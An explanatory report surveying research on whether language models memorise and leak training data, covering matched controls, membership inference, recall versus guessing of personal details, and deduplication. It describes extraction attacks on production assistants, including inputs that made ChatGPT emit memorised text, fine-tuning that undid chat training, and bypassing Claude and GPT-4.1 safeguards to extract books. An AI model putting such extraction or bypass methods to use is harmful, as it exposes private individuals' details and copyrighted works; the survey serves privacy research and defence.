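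The 2019 canary 281265017 would meet this definition. It ranked first among a billion candidates, and its probability of at least 1 in 25,000 means that roughly 75,000 attempts would be enough. Many other secrets meet only one of the two conditions. Anyone assessing the danger from strangers using a chat window should consider the number of queries, but a person who wants to know whether a company's model still holds their data may care only about the first condition.

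Courts face a similar choice in copyright cases. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) say that under current law, judges will most likely find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they call this unsatisfying as policy. Both also worked on the matched comparison, which they and their coauthors hope will help courts judge expert testimony about extraction.

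### What the comparison needs, and what a failure means

Poorly chosen controls can bias the comparison in two ways. If they are harder to predict than the passage under test, the threshold will be too low and the real false-positive rate will be higher than the stated one. If some of them contain training text, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss real memorisation. The second error can be large. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from the training data, and removing them raised the measured rate of memorisation from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

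Sometimes there is no good control, meaning closely matched text that the model was not trained on. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a researcher would have to use other detective fiction, which is a looser match. Hayes and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they checked their Enron results in 2024. They used emails from a collection for testing spam filters, which Pythia 2.8B had not been trained on. They found that 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing in the model's output within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. The gap is wide enough to be convincing, but some of it may reflect differences between business correspondence and the spam collection.

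A passage that fails the test may still be memorised, because the test covers only the prompts and decoding method the researcher tried. Another prompt might extract more of the text, as happened with GPT-2 and the digits of pi.

One common reason for the prompt to differ is that many products place other text before the user's words, such as instructions or documents found by a search. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*. They measured how likely three open chat models were to produce the 32-token suffix of each of 50,000 web passages when given the prefix alone, after a related document and after an unrelated one.

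Most passages that were extractable from the prefix alone stayed extractable when either document was placed before the prefix, especially with prefixes of 128 tokens. The passages that changed were mainly those close to the cutoff. Adding a document moved them below the cutoff more often than above it, which agrees with earlier findings that retrieved documents reduce leakage. But some passages were extractable only with a document before the prefix, so a test that uses the prefix alone would miss them.

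These results don't overturn the standard test, which gives much the same answer with or without context for strongly memorised passages and long prefixes. The study's cutoff was also very low, at a probability of about 1 in 9 million for the whole suffix. A passage that just crosses it would take about 27 million attempts to extract with 95% confidence, so many of the changes near the cutoff would make no practical difference. A developer who wants to know what a particular product leaks should still run the test with that product's usual instructions and documents.

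### How well membership inference works now

Membership inference, which tests only whether a text was in the training data, depends just as heavily on the comparison. Researchers usually report its success as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

A high score on a membership inference benchmark can reflect differences between the training texts and the unseen texts other than whether a model trained on them. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.958 on WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark. WikiMIA takes its training texts from Wikipedia articles created before 2017 and its unseen texts from articles created after January 1, 2023. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work by Debeshee Das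 and colleagues, who found that a program could separate groups divided by date without using the language model, presumably by picking up on the names and events of each period.

The scores fall sharply when the training and unseen texts are better matched. The benchmark *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches them on three characteristics and checks the unseen texts against the training data. The best existing attack reached an AUC of only 0.68. Curated mathematical text was much easier to detect than any other kind.

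The Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2 also separated its two groups by date, but the periods were adjacent rather than at least six years apart, which should make the problem much smaller. Still, if articles from 2024 were harder to predict because their subjects were new, the false-positive floor would be somewhat too low.

More powerful attacks do not help much either. In 2025 experiments with more than 4,000 models, Hayes and colleagues used an attack that involves training many similar models, some with the text in question and some without, and then checking which group the target model's loss on that text resembles. Even with 128 comparison models, the AUC peaked at 0.699 for a target with 85 million parameters, and was 0.553 for one with a billion. For many texts, the result could change with the random order of the training data. Few attackers could afford to train the comparison models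 needed to attack a large commercial model.

Repetition makes the attack stronger, as it does with extraction. When the researchers trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. With a larger model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes. Results from models trained once on a huge dataset may therefore understate the risk for a model fine-tuned repeatedly on a small dataset.

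Membership inference works better on whole collections, because combining many weak signals is a much easier statistical problem than judging one text. *Excess Separability* describes a method by Pratyush Maini and colleagues that does this across a dataset. A newspaper with thousands of articles might use it to show that a developer had trained on its archive, but it would be of little use to Maren Holt, who has only one notice to test.

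## Do models recall personal details or guess them from the prompt?

If a prompt says that Jane Doe works at Acme and ends with "Jane Doe's email is", a model might answer jane.doe@acme.com. The address may well be correct, but it does not show that the model has memorised anything about her. Many companies build email addresses from their employees' names, so the model could have guessed it from the prompt. A matched comparison would detect this by running the same test on similar people who were not in the training data, because a model that was guessing would do equally well on them. Some well-known results on personal data come from tests without this comparison.

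### Recall, association and inference

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, distinguished two ways in which a model can reveal a stored detail. In recall, the prompt is the text that came before the detail in the training data. A model that continues "To join, ring Maren Holt on" with the right number is recalling the choir's notice. In association, the prompt contains the person's name in words that a stranger might write, such as "Maren Holt's phone number is". (Huang and colleagues use "memorisation" for recall alone, although association also requires stored information.)

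A model can guess a personal detail without having stored any information about the person. Given the name Maren Holt, it might produce maren.holt@gmail.com because many addresses follow that pattern, and sometimes the guess will be right.

Association would be most useful to an attacker targeting a particular person, since the attacker probably knows the name but not the surrounding text. As Huang and colleagues point out, someone who has found the surrounding text can read the address that follows it. Recall is more of a problem when a model produces the detail by accident, or when an attacker guesses part of a standard text such as an email header.

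### Do models beat a simple rule?

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, which were in the models' training data. They left out addresses at enron.com because the pattern first.last@enron.com makes them easy to guess.

When given the 200 tokens before each address, the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, produced 285 of the addresses (8.8%). When given only "the email address of" and the person's name, it produced one. A prompt that imitated the header of a quoted email produced 40 (1.24%), but the same prompt without its "Original Message" and "From" lines produced none. If the model had linked names to addresses, those lines should have made little difference. The researchers concluded that the longer header had triggered recall.

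Another test used the header prompt on an equal number of Enron addresses that were not in the training data. The model got 0.19% of these right. At that rate, guessing would explain about 6 of the 40 successes, and memorisation would explain the rest.

The model appeared to recall far more addresses when the prompt revealed the domain, the part of the address after the @. With five example pairs from the same domain, it produced 37% of the addresses. But the researchers also wrote a simple program that found the most common format in the five examples, such as first initial plus surname, and applied it to the new name. The program got 47% right without any training on the Enron emails.

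This rule is useful for judging the results of DecodingTrust, a set of trustworthiness tests published in 2023. Its privacy tests tried OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on about 3,300 of the same name and address pairs. Some prompts contained the 50, 100 or 200 tokens before an address. Others contained the person's name, with or without the domain, and up to five example pairs.

The table shows the share of email addresses each model got right. In every row except the first, the prompt used the wording "the email address of [name] is".

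| What the prompt contained | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The preceding 200 tokens | 5.23% | 3.19% | 8.80% | not applicable |
| Name and five examples from other domains | 0.15% | 0.30% | 0.59% | not applicable |
| Name and correct domain | 0.21% | 18.80% | 11.77% | 15.75% |
| Name and five examples from the correct domain | 27.72% | 48.19% | 37.06% | 46.85% |

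DecodingTrust compared GPT-4's 48% with GPT-Neo's 37% and took the difference as a sign that larger models leak more of their training data. It did not compare GPT-4's score with the rule's, which was little more than one percentage point lower. Most of that 48% could therefore be guesswork.

GPT-4's errors also suggest that it guesses addresses from the prompt. With slightly different wording and five examples from other domains, it got the part before the @ right for 22% of people but the domain for only 1.3%. A person's name often reveals the first part but rarely the domain. The paper suggests that supplying the domain helps the model find the stored address, since the model then gets the first part right more often too. But five examples from one company also show how that company forms its addresses, and the rule's accuracy rose from 16% to 47% for that reason alone.

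The results with preceding text are better evidence of recall, though the text may itself contain clues. OpenAI had not said whether it trained either model on the Enron emails, so the results rest on the assumption that it did. Both models are now long out of date. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) repeated this part of the test on Llama 2. The base versions, which had no training as chat assistants, produced fewer than 1% of the addresses even with 200 tokens of context, and the chat versions produced essentially none.

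### A control with invented addresses

*LLM-PBE* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which also had Song as its last author, is a toolkit for measuring privacy risks in language models. One of its experiments used Pythia models of several sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order. The researchers could extract more Enron addresses as model size increased. Extraction also rose proportionally faster than the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a test of simple science questions.

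Because larger models are also better at guessing, Li and colleagues ran the same attack on invented email addresses in the same format. No model could have memorised these, so any correct answer had to be a guess. Accuracy was zero in most cases, and the researchers concluded that the models had memorised the Enron addresses.

However, one address can be harder to guess than another in the same format. For instance, a made-up domain would be much harder to guess than enron.com. The result makes pure guesswork unlikely, but it does not show what share of the extracted Enron addresses the models had recalled.

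A correct answer is also stronger evidence of recall for some types of detail than for others. Li and colleagues tested Llama 2 on rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, using only details that occurred once in the collection. Without fine-tuning on the rulings, the model correctly filled in 2.6% of places, 0.8% of names and 0.3% of dates. The researchers suggest that it could infer some places from the rest of the ruling, which may name the country.

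### The case that most reported leaks are guesses

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest argument against assuming that correct answers are memorised. The researchers tested three multilingual models with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. All three were trained on mC4, a public collection of web pages, from which the researchers took names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages.

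The researchers first tested recall by giving each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number. The largest model correctly completed 1.08% of the email addresses (527) and 0.23% of the phone numbers (118). The researchers then asked how much of each answer was already in the prompt.

Their measure is the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share, as a fraction of the answer's length. If $s$ is the answer and $p$ the prompt, both without punctuation or capitals, the overlap is

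$$c(s,p) = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}$$

where LCS is the length of that longest shared run. For an email address, they compute the overlap separately for the parts before and after the @, ignoring endings such as .com, and average the two in proportion to their lengths.

Suppose the prompt is "name: Maren Holt, email:" and the correct answer is maren.holt@gmail.com. The prompt contains all nine letters of "marenholt" and, in "email", four of the five letters of "gmail", so the overlap is (9 + 4)/14, or 0.93. If the address were kestrel47@gmail.com, the longest run that "kestrel47" shared with the prompt would be "re", and the overlap would be (2 + 4)/14, or 0.43. A model that produced kestrel47 from this prompt would almost certainly have memorised it.

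For the 13-billion-parameter model, the average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. The gap was wider for phone numbers, at 0.85 and 0.18. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate for email addresses fell to nearly zero in every language. They also inspected the phone numbers by hand and found that many prompts already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number. A model given the fax number 555-0143 could guess the telephone number 555-0142 with little memorisation.

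Models linked a name to the right contact details even less often. Given a name and sometimes another contact detail, the largest model produced the right email address for 0.06% of prompts. Of these 172 correct addresses, 143 were Gmail addresses, mostly with the owner's name before the @. The few phone numbers it got right were all Russian, and in each case the prompt included an email address that contained the phone number's digits.

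Luo and colleagues argue that confusing guesses with memories also misdirects attempts to stop models leaking personal details. They mention *Private Memorization Editing* (2025), a method that alters models for this purpose and uses Huang and colleagues' two tests. If a model had only guessed Jane Doe's address, there would be no stored address to remove.

### What the overlap test can and cannot show

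A model may have memorised a detail that overlaps heavily with the prompt, rather than guessed it. For example, it could have memorised maren.holt@gmail.com from a web page, but a test that excludes easily guessed addresses wouldn't count this as recall. The near-zero rate applies only to addresses and numbers that are hard to work out from the prompt.

A separate experiment provides better evidence about the easy cases. Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 further examples and removed any whose email address appeared in the training data. At each level of overlap, the model succeeded about as often on the remaining examples as on the training examples, as we would expect if most of its correct answers were guesses.

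The researchers also ran eight membership inference tests, with results close to chance, but this is weaker evidence because such tests are unreliable.

Their conclusion is well supported for these three models and this collection of web pages, but it may not apply to others. They tested each prompt once, with greedy decoding, which can miss details that would appear in repeated samples. They did not study fine-tuning. When they repeated the recall test on the Enron emails with GPT-J, an English-language model with 6 billion parameters, the average overlap was 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses, a weaker contrast than the 0.90 and 0.50 in the multilingual test.

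Individual details can also leak when the average is near zero. The results for separate languages include at least five hits from the two larger models with an overlap of a third or less, including an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Belarusian email address with an overlap of zero. Some of these may be helplines or other details repeated on thousands of pages. But if one is a private person's number, the low average does not reduce the harm to that person.

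### Details that a model could not have guessed

The objection that models guess details from the prompt does not apply to the card numbers that Carlini and colleagues recovered from models trained on Enron emails, because an employee's name gives no clue to a random 16-digit number. Nor does it apply to the long random strings that GPT-2 reproduced.

Some email addresses are hard to guess. Of the 285 addresses that GPT-Neo produced from 200 tokens of context, 42 (1.3% of all the addresses tested) fitted none of the 28 name patterns that Huang and colleagues had identified. The model probably recalled most of these 42, although it could have copied any that appeared in those 200 tokens.

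Another way to rule out clues is to give the model no name. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) prompted seven models from the Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J families with email headers whose fields, such as "From:" and "Subject:", were empty. They sampled 5,000 continuations per run and compared every email address and phone number in them with the Enron emails in the training data.

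They found that simply counting things that look like addresses greatly exaggerates the leak. When they used prompts such as "please send an email to", GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different email addresses per run, but only 27 of them were in the Enron data. Of 939 phone numbers, 15 were. (These are minimum figures, because an address from elsewhere in the Pile would not count.)

The blank headers produced more real addresses. With them, GPT-J generated 374 real Enron addresses per run, about as many as when the prompt contained the first twelve words of a real email. Among the Pythia models, the count rose from 6 for the model with 160 million parameters to 263 for the one with 1.4 billion. The share of generated addresses that were real also rose with size, so the larger models' higher counts were not only due to generating more addresses.

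Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that a model might produce a real address by luck if it adds @enron.com to a common name. Their data on repetition helps to distinguish lucky guesses from recall. The table shows what share of the addresses and numbers in the training data appeared in at least one of the study's 63 runs.

| Occurrences in training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
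|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

The phone numbers are the better evidence of memorisation. Office numbers often share their first six digits, so a model that has learned those digits will sometimes complete a real number by chance. But this should happen about as often for a number that occurs once in the training text as for one that occurs 50 times. Chance can therefore explain little more than the 1.4% in the first row, and the 26.3% in the last row must be mostly memorisation. The argument is weaker for email addresses, because the ones that occur most often may also follow the standard format, which would make them easier to guess.

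Luo and colleagues also tried prompts without names, such as "Please list some phone numbers", and concluded that the leakage was negligible. About 0.3% of what the largest model produced was real, including 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers. Some of the email addresses were generic, beginning with info@ or service@. The phone number matches are hard to interpret because a large collection of web pages contains so many phone numbers that random digits will sometimes match one. Counting matches with real phone numbers that were not in the training data would have shown how many to expect by chance.

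Repetition may explain much of the difference between the two studies. People's contact details recur throughout the Enron emails, in signatures and quoted replies. A blank header also closely resembles the start of a training document, while a request for a list of phone numbers doesn't resemble the web pages where most people's numbers appear.

### Planted biographies and newer models

*Hubble* (2025) avoids some of this uncertainty by planting the personal data. It compares pairs of models, one trained on ordinary text and the other on the same kind of text with added biographies, some of which appeared many times. Both kinds of model learned general associations, such as which birthplaces and universities are likely for someone of a given nationality. Correctly naming someone's birthplace is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised their biography.

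The email test controlled for clues differently. The researchers asked the models to choose between the correct address and alternatives that shared most of its characters, so resemblance to the person's name gave little help. A model with 8 billion parameters still chose correctly for 86% of the biographies that occurred most often in its training data. This shows that a model can link a specific address to a person after enough repetition, but the 86% is not an extraction rate, because choosing an address from a list is much easier than producing it.

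*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) applied a similar idea to real people, testing 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters on facts about 200 individuals. The method ranks a true fact, such as a person's birthplace, against false alternatives, using several wordings of the same prompt. True facts ranked higher in larger models and for people with a greater presence on the web. A model can still rank a true fact highly by inference, since a person's name may suggest their nationality. But a name gives little indication of how many web pages mention the person, so this kind of inference is less likely to explain the link with web presence.

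None of these studies tested a current commercial model. Researchers need to know what was in the training data to separate recall from guessing, and the leading developers do not publish theirs. Even with open models, researchers have few options. Makhlouf and colleagues describe the Enron emails as the only public collection that is both part of a known training set and rich in real personal data. A developer, however, could run a matched comparison on its own training data.

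## How much do chat assistants and models fine-tuned on private records leak?

Most people use language models through a chat assistant such as ChatGPT. To build one, developers take a base model, which continues text, and train it further to answer questions in conversation and decline some requests. The assistant usually reveals much less training text than the base model, partly because it replies to the user's words instead of continuing them. Someone who types "To join, ring Maren Holt on" may get a question back rather than the rest of the choir's notice. The assistant may also refuse if its developer has trained it not to recite training text or give out personal details.

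Neither change necessarily removes the notice from the model's parameters. Experiments on ChatGPT in 2023 showed that an assistant can retain a lot of memorised text even if it hardly ever reveals any.

### What researchers extracted from ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues first tested models that had no chat training. They prompted each one with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and measured the share that fell in runs of at least 50 tokens exactly matching existing text. The share ranged from 0.03% for a small OPT model to 1.4% for RedPajama 7B, another open model. When they generated far more text with the 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, they recovered about a third of a set of passages that the model could complete from their true prefixes. An attacker without the training data can therefore recover a good part of what discoverable extraction finds.

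The same approach seemed to fail on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Only 0.02% of its output was memorised text, compared with 0.85% for a related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to chat. Either the chat model had memorised much less, or its chat training was preventing it from reproducing what it had memorised.

The researchers then found a type of input that made the assistant abandon its usual behaviour and produce text like a base model's. Memorised text became about 150 times more common. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200 in usage fees. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the work, reports 27,171. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long.

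OpenAI had not published its training data, so the team checked the output against the same nine terabytes of web text they used for GPT-2. They chose the 50-token minimum by looking for overlaps with newer news articles. Apart from quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that length to be safe. The check misses a lot of memorised text. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 online but only 70 in their own collection.

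Discoverable extraction, the usual method, can badly underestimate what a chat model has memorised. The team took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed 3.5% of them correctly, although it had already produced every one. The sibling model completed 75%. A developer who tests only the finished assistant this way could conclude that it has memorised almost nothing.

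In the 2023 version, Nasr and colleagues examined 15,000 outputs and found memorised personal details in 16.9%. They counted names and web addresses as well as contact details, which may be why they estimated that only dozens of people were affected. The 2025 version reports phone numbers or email addresses in 9.5% of 15,309 outputs, identified by automatic pattern-matching that can make mistakes. Both figures describe output produced under attack, so they don't measure how often an ordinary conversation reveals someone's phone number.

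The team told OpenAI about the flaw in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. The 2025 paper reports that this attack no longer works but doesn't say what OpenAI changed. It also describes a different attack that used a small amount of further training to undo the models' chat behaviour. The table shows how many of about 1,000 outputs contained a memorised passage, not counting text from the further training.

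| Model | As released | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 0% | 3.7% |

For the two OpenAI models, this is strong evidence that chat training had hidden memorised text without erasing it. The evidence is weaker for Llama 2, because further training brought memorised text back in only 3.7% of outputs, compared with 9.6% for the base version. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the rest may still be in the model but harder to extract. The attack produced a phone number or email address in only three outputs from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4.

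### Whole books from newer assistants

Later assistants also reproduced long passages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from a book and then repeatedly asked for more of the text. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

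| Model | Share of book reproduced | Longest passage in words | Cost of the continuation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 before either model complied. The other two models didn't require this step at the start, though the researchers chose some later settings to avoid output filters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first Harry Potter chapter, but it may still have memorised the rest.

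Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the four models by these figures, because they used different settings for each model and mostly report the best run. As a control, they tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained. None of the models could continue even its opening.

The study provides little evidence about how easily someone could extract a private person's details. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was already known to have memorised most of the books heavily, and many copies of famous novels exist online. Even so, most of the experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. Extraction failed on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel from 2012, and the choir's notice is more like that book than like Harry Potter.

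Another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, makes the larger claim that fine-tuned versions of leading models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* prompted the models with detailed plot summaries, generated 100 outputs for each excerpt, and counted any match of five or more words anywhere in the book. Because the outputs are about 100 times as long as the book, phrases like "two cups on the table" will sometimes match by coincidence, and a summary may reveal some of the wording. The study also lacked a matched comparison with books the models had never processed.

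Cooper, who also worked on the ChatGPT and book studies, accepts that the longest matches in the disputed paper, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction, but objects to the 85–90% figure. That objection seems right.

### How often does it happen in ordinary use?

Developers have published some memorisation tests of their own. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, Google tested whether PaLM 2 would output planted canaries, and measured how often Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 reproduced sampled training passages exactly or approximately. These models are all old now, and no comparable rate seems to be public for the leading assistants of 2026. A low rate for a newer model could mean that it had memorised little, or that the developer had tested only the chat version.

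The best evidence on ordinary conversations comes from a lawsuit by news organisations, including the New York Times, against OpenAI and Microsoft for copying their articles. During the case, OpenAI had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports the figures from motions that both sides filed on September 4, 2026. OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word repetition in those conversations, or about one in 830,000.

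The publishers' experts calculated similar or lower rates, from 0.00011% for the Times down to 0.000002% for The Intercept. The Intercept figure is less than one conversation in 20 million, so that expert must have divided by a larger total, perhaps the number of individual replies. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

Deliberate attempts to extract the articles gave higher but still low figures. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models OpenAI had never publicly released. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case and, on average, less than 4.4% of each. The two sides therefore seem to disagree less about the count than about whether models should be tested with everyday conversations or determined attacks.

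The figure of one in 830,000 is only loosely relevant to personal data. The experts were looking for passages from news articles, and their search would miss a phone number or home address. The rate also reflects any filters ChatGPT applied to its output at the time. Still, it suggests that long word-for-word copying is very rare when nobody is trying to cause it, at least for these publishers' work.

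### Models fine-tuned on private records

A model trained on the public web mostly memorises text that someone could also find with a search engine. The danger is greater when a hospital, bank or shop fine-tunes a model on its own records, because the model may then be the only way for an outsider to reach them. Fine-tuning datasets are also much smaller, so each record has more influence on the model, and developers often train on them several times.

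Models can leak text from later stages of training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered significant amounts of the data that developers had used to teach open models to follow instructions, solve maths problems and behave safely. Chat training can therefore hide text that the base model memorised while adding new text for the model to memorise.

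*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied bots that book restaurants, trains and hotels. During a conversation, the bot keeps a short structured record of what the customer wants, for example "restaurant: food = Italian, area = centre, people = 3". It learns from past conversations how to write these records. The researchers tested whether an attacker who didn't have those conversations could recover the records.

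Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 8,438 conversations from MultiWOZ, a public benchmark, training only a small set of extra parameters to limit overfitting. The attacker in their experiments could see the model's probabilities and make it start writing a record. The researchers ranked the resulting records and checked the top 100 against the training data.

When the attacker knew nothing about a record, existing ranking methods were right at most 26% of the time. A new score raised this to 42%. It compares the probability the model assigns to the rest of a record given its beginning with the probability it assigns to the same text on its own, so stock phrases no longer rank highest. For individual values, such as a restaurant's name, the best result was 76%. When the attacker already knew part of a record, the best results were over 70% for whole records and 100% for individual values.

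These percentages probably overstate how much the bot had memorised. Zhang and colleagues counted a generated record as extracted if it matched all or part of any training record. Many matches contained only one or two details, and a record such as "train: day = Friday, people = 2" could easily match by chance. The attacks that started from part of a record also used real fragments of the training data, which an outsider would have to get from a source such as a leaked log.

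The study identified a training choice that makes memorisation more likely. Developers of such bots usually turn each step of a conversation into a separate training example that contains the whole record so far. If a customer mentions a price range at the start of a ten-step conversation, the model trains on that detail ten times, but it trains on a detail from the last step only once. This helps explain why extraction initially became harder as the attacker knew more of a record, even though a longer prefix usually makes it easier. The remaining details tended to come from late in the conversation, so they had appeared less often in training. Precision began to rise again only when the attacker knew more than about six details. The researchers suggest training on whole conversations instead.

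Their claim that a customer's own words cannot leak, because the bot learns to predict only the records and replies, is too strong. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that in this kind of training the input still affects how the model's parameters change, even though the model never has to predict it.

### Which training choices raise or lower leakage

The experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues with planted codes separate memorisation from guessing better, because the codes are random. In the banking experiment, they planted 64 codes among about 10,000 training examples and fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on them. The model memorised the codes in the same training run that raised its accuracy at sorting customers' queries from 56% to more than 91%.

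That model hardly memorised codes that it could copy from the customer's message. The same happened with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. The researchers trained it to type a reference code, which was either visible in a screenshot or blacked out. With visible codes, median exposure was only 1.4 bits after 128 appearances, close to chance. With blacked-out codes, it reached the maximum of 14.3 after four. (That maximum means only that the code ranked first among 20,000 candidates, out of nearly nine trillion possible codes.)

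When the screenshot showed the code in binary form, exposure was usually between these two extremes. The model could in principle have worked out the code from the binary each time, but this was harder than copying it, and the model memorised more.

If a company tries to protect its customers by removing account numbers from their messages but leaves the numbers in the replies, the model can no longer copy them and has to memorise them. Removing the numbers from both would avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about booking bots, and propose having the bot copy details from the conversation.

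As in the banking experiment, a code's exposure depended on the other codes in the data. In the image experiment, codes that appeared once had a median exposure of 4.1, or roughly 1,160th place among the 20,000 candidates. When the researchers added other codes that appeared 8 or 16 times, the median for the single-appearance codes rose to 7.0, or about 157th place. Codes that appeared twice were memorised more strongly when the two appearances were far apart in training than when they were close together, perhaps because the earlier one then came when the updates were larger.

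A company therefore cannot judge the risk to a record from how often it appears alone. It would have to plant codes that resemble its real secrets, in the same places and at similar frequencies, and test whether the finished model reveals them. It could also fine-tune with differential privacy to reduce the risk.

Neither of these 2026 studies used real customer or medical records. MultiWOZ is a public benchmark, and the codes were invented. The 2019 Enron experiment was more realistic in one respect, because its card numbers came from real private emails, but its models were tiny by today's standards.

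### Does memorisation deserve so much attention?

In their argument that researchers worry too much about memorisation, Mireshghallah and Li distinguish five ways in which AI systems can expose personal data:

- A model reproduces text from its training data.
- A provider exposes users' conversations, for example through a security breach, a misleading consent screen or a court order.
- An assistant with access to someone's files or messages passes their contents to an outsider.
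- A model infers something private, such as a person's location, from a photo or text that seems harmless.
- A model searches the web and assembles scattered facts about a person.

They found that 92% of the privacy papers they surveyed dealt with the first problem or with cryptographic protection against the second. Less than 8% dealt with the last three combined. Yet some of the neglected leaks require very little skill to exploit. In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code, and people often use such details to recover passwords. More than 370,000 conversations with Grok became public through shared links, without any attack on the model.

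The 92% includes the work on cryptography, so it does not by itself show that memorisation gets too much attention. A count of papers also measures effort rather than harm. A hard technical problem may need more papers than a misleading consent screen, which a company could fix by redesigning it.

Some of their own evidence makes memorisation look more important. They say that by September 2025 the major providers had all moved to training on many consumers' chats unless people opted out. Anthropic, which had previously asked for permission, switched that month and extended its storage of those chats from 30 days to five years. People tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, so these chats put much more sensitive text into training data than web pages do.

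Memorised data is also unusually hard to remove. A provider can disable a shared link or delete a stored conversation, but once people have downloaded a model, nobody can erase a memorised phone number from every copy.

Priorities should probably depend on where the data is. Maren Holt's number is on the choir's website, so a stranger could find it far more easily with a search tool than with an extraction attack, and Mireshghallah and Li are right about cases like this. If she had instead given the number to a clinic that fine-tuned a model on its patients' messages, a web search would find nothing, and extracting it from the model would be one of the few ways a stranger could get it.

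## How far do deduplication and scrubbing reduce the risk?

Developers can reduce memorisation by cleaning the text before training. Deduplication removes repeated text, so the model trains on each passage fewer times. Scrubbing removes personal data that a program can recognise. Xiong and colleagues argue that every developer should clean training data, because other protections are hard to scale or lack formal guarantees. Cleaning has no formal guarantee either, but it takes few resources, and there is strong evidence that it helps.

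### Finding repeated text

C4, a public collection of web text, has about 360 million documents. Checking every pair for duplicates would take about 65 quadrillion comparisons, so *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) used two faster methods.

The first finds exact repeats with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of a text. The program joins all the documents into one long string, takes the suffix that starts at each position, and sorts these suffixes alphabetically. For the word "banana", the result is:

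| Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 6 | a |
| 4 | ana |
| 2 | anana |
| 1 | banana |
| 5 | na |
| 3 | nana |

Sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other, so the program only has to compare neighbours. The second and third rows both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice, starting at positions 4 and 2. Lee and colleagues looked for neighbours that shared at least 50 tokens. When two documents shared such a stretch, the researchers deleted it from one of them.

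The second method, MinHash, finds documents that are nearly the same. Take two versions of the choir's notice, "To join, ring Maren Holt on 555-0142" and "To join, call Maren Holt on 555-0142". Each has six pairs of neighbouring words. Four pairs occur in both notices, and there are eight different pairs in total. The similarity of the notices is the number of shared pairs divided by the total:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{4}{8} = 0.5$$

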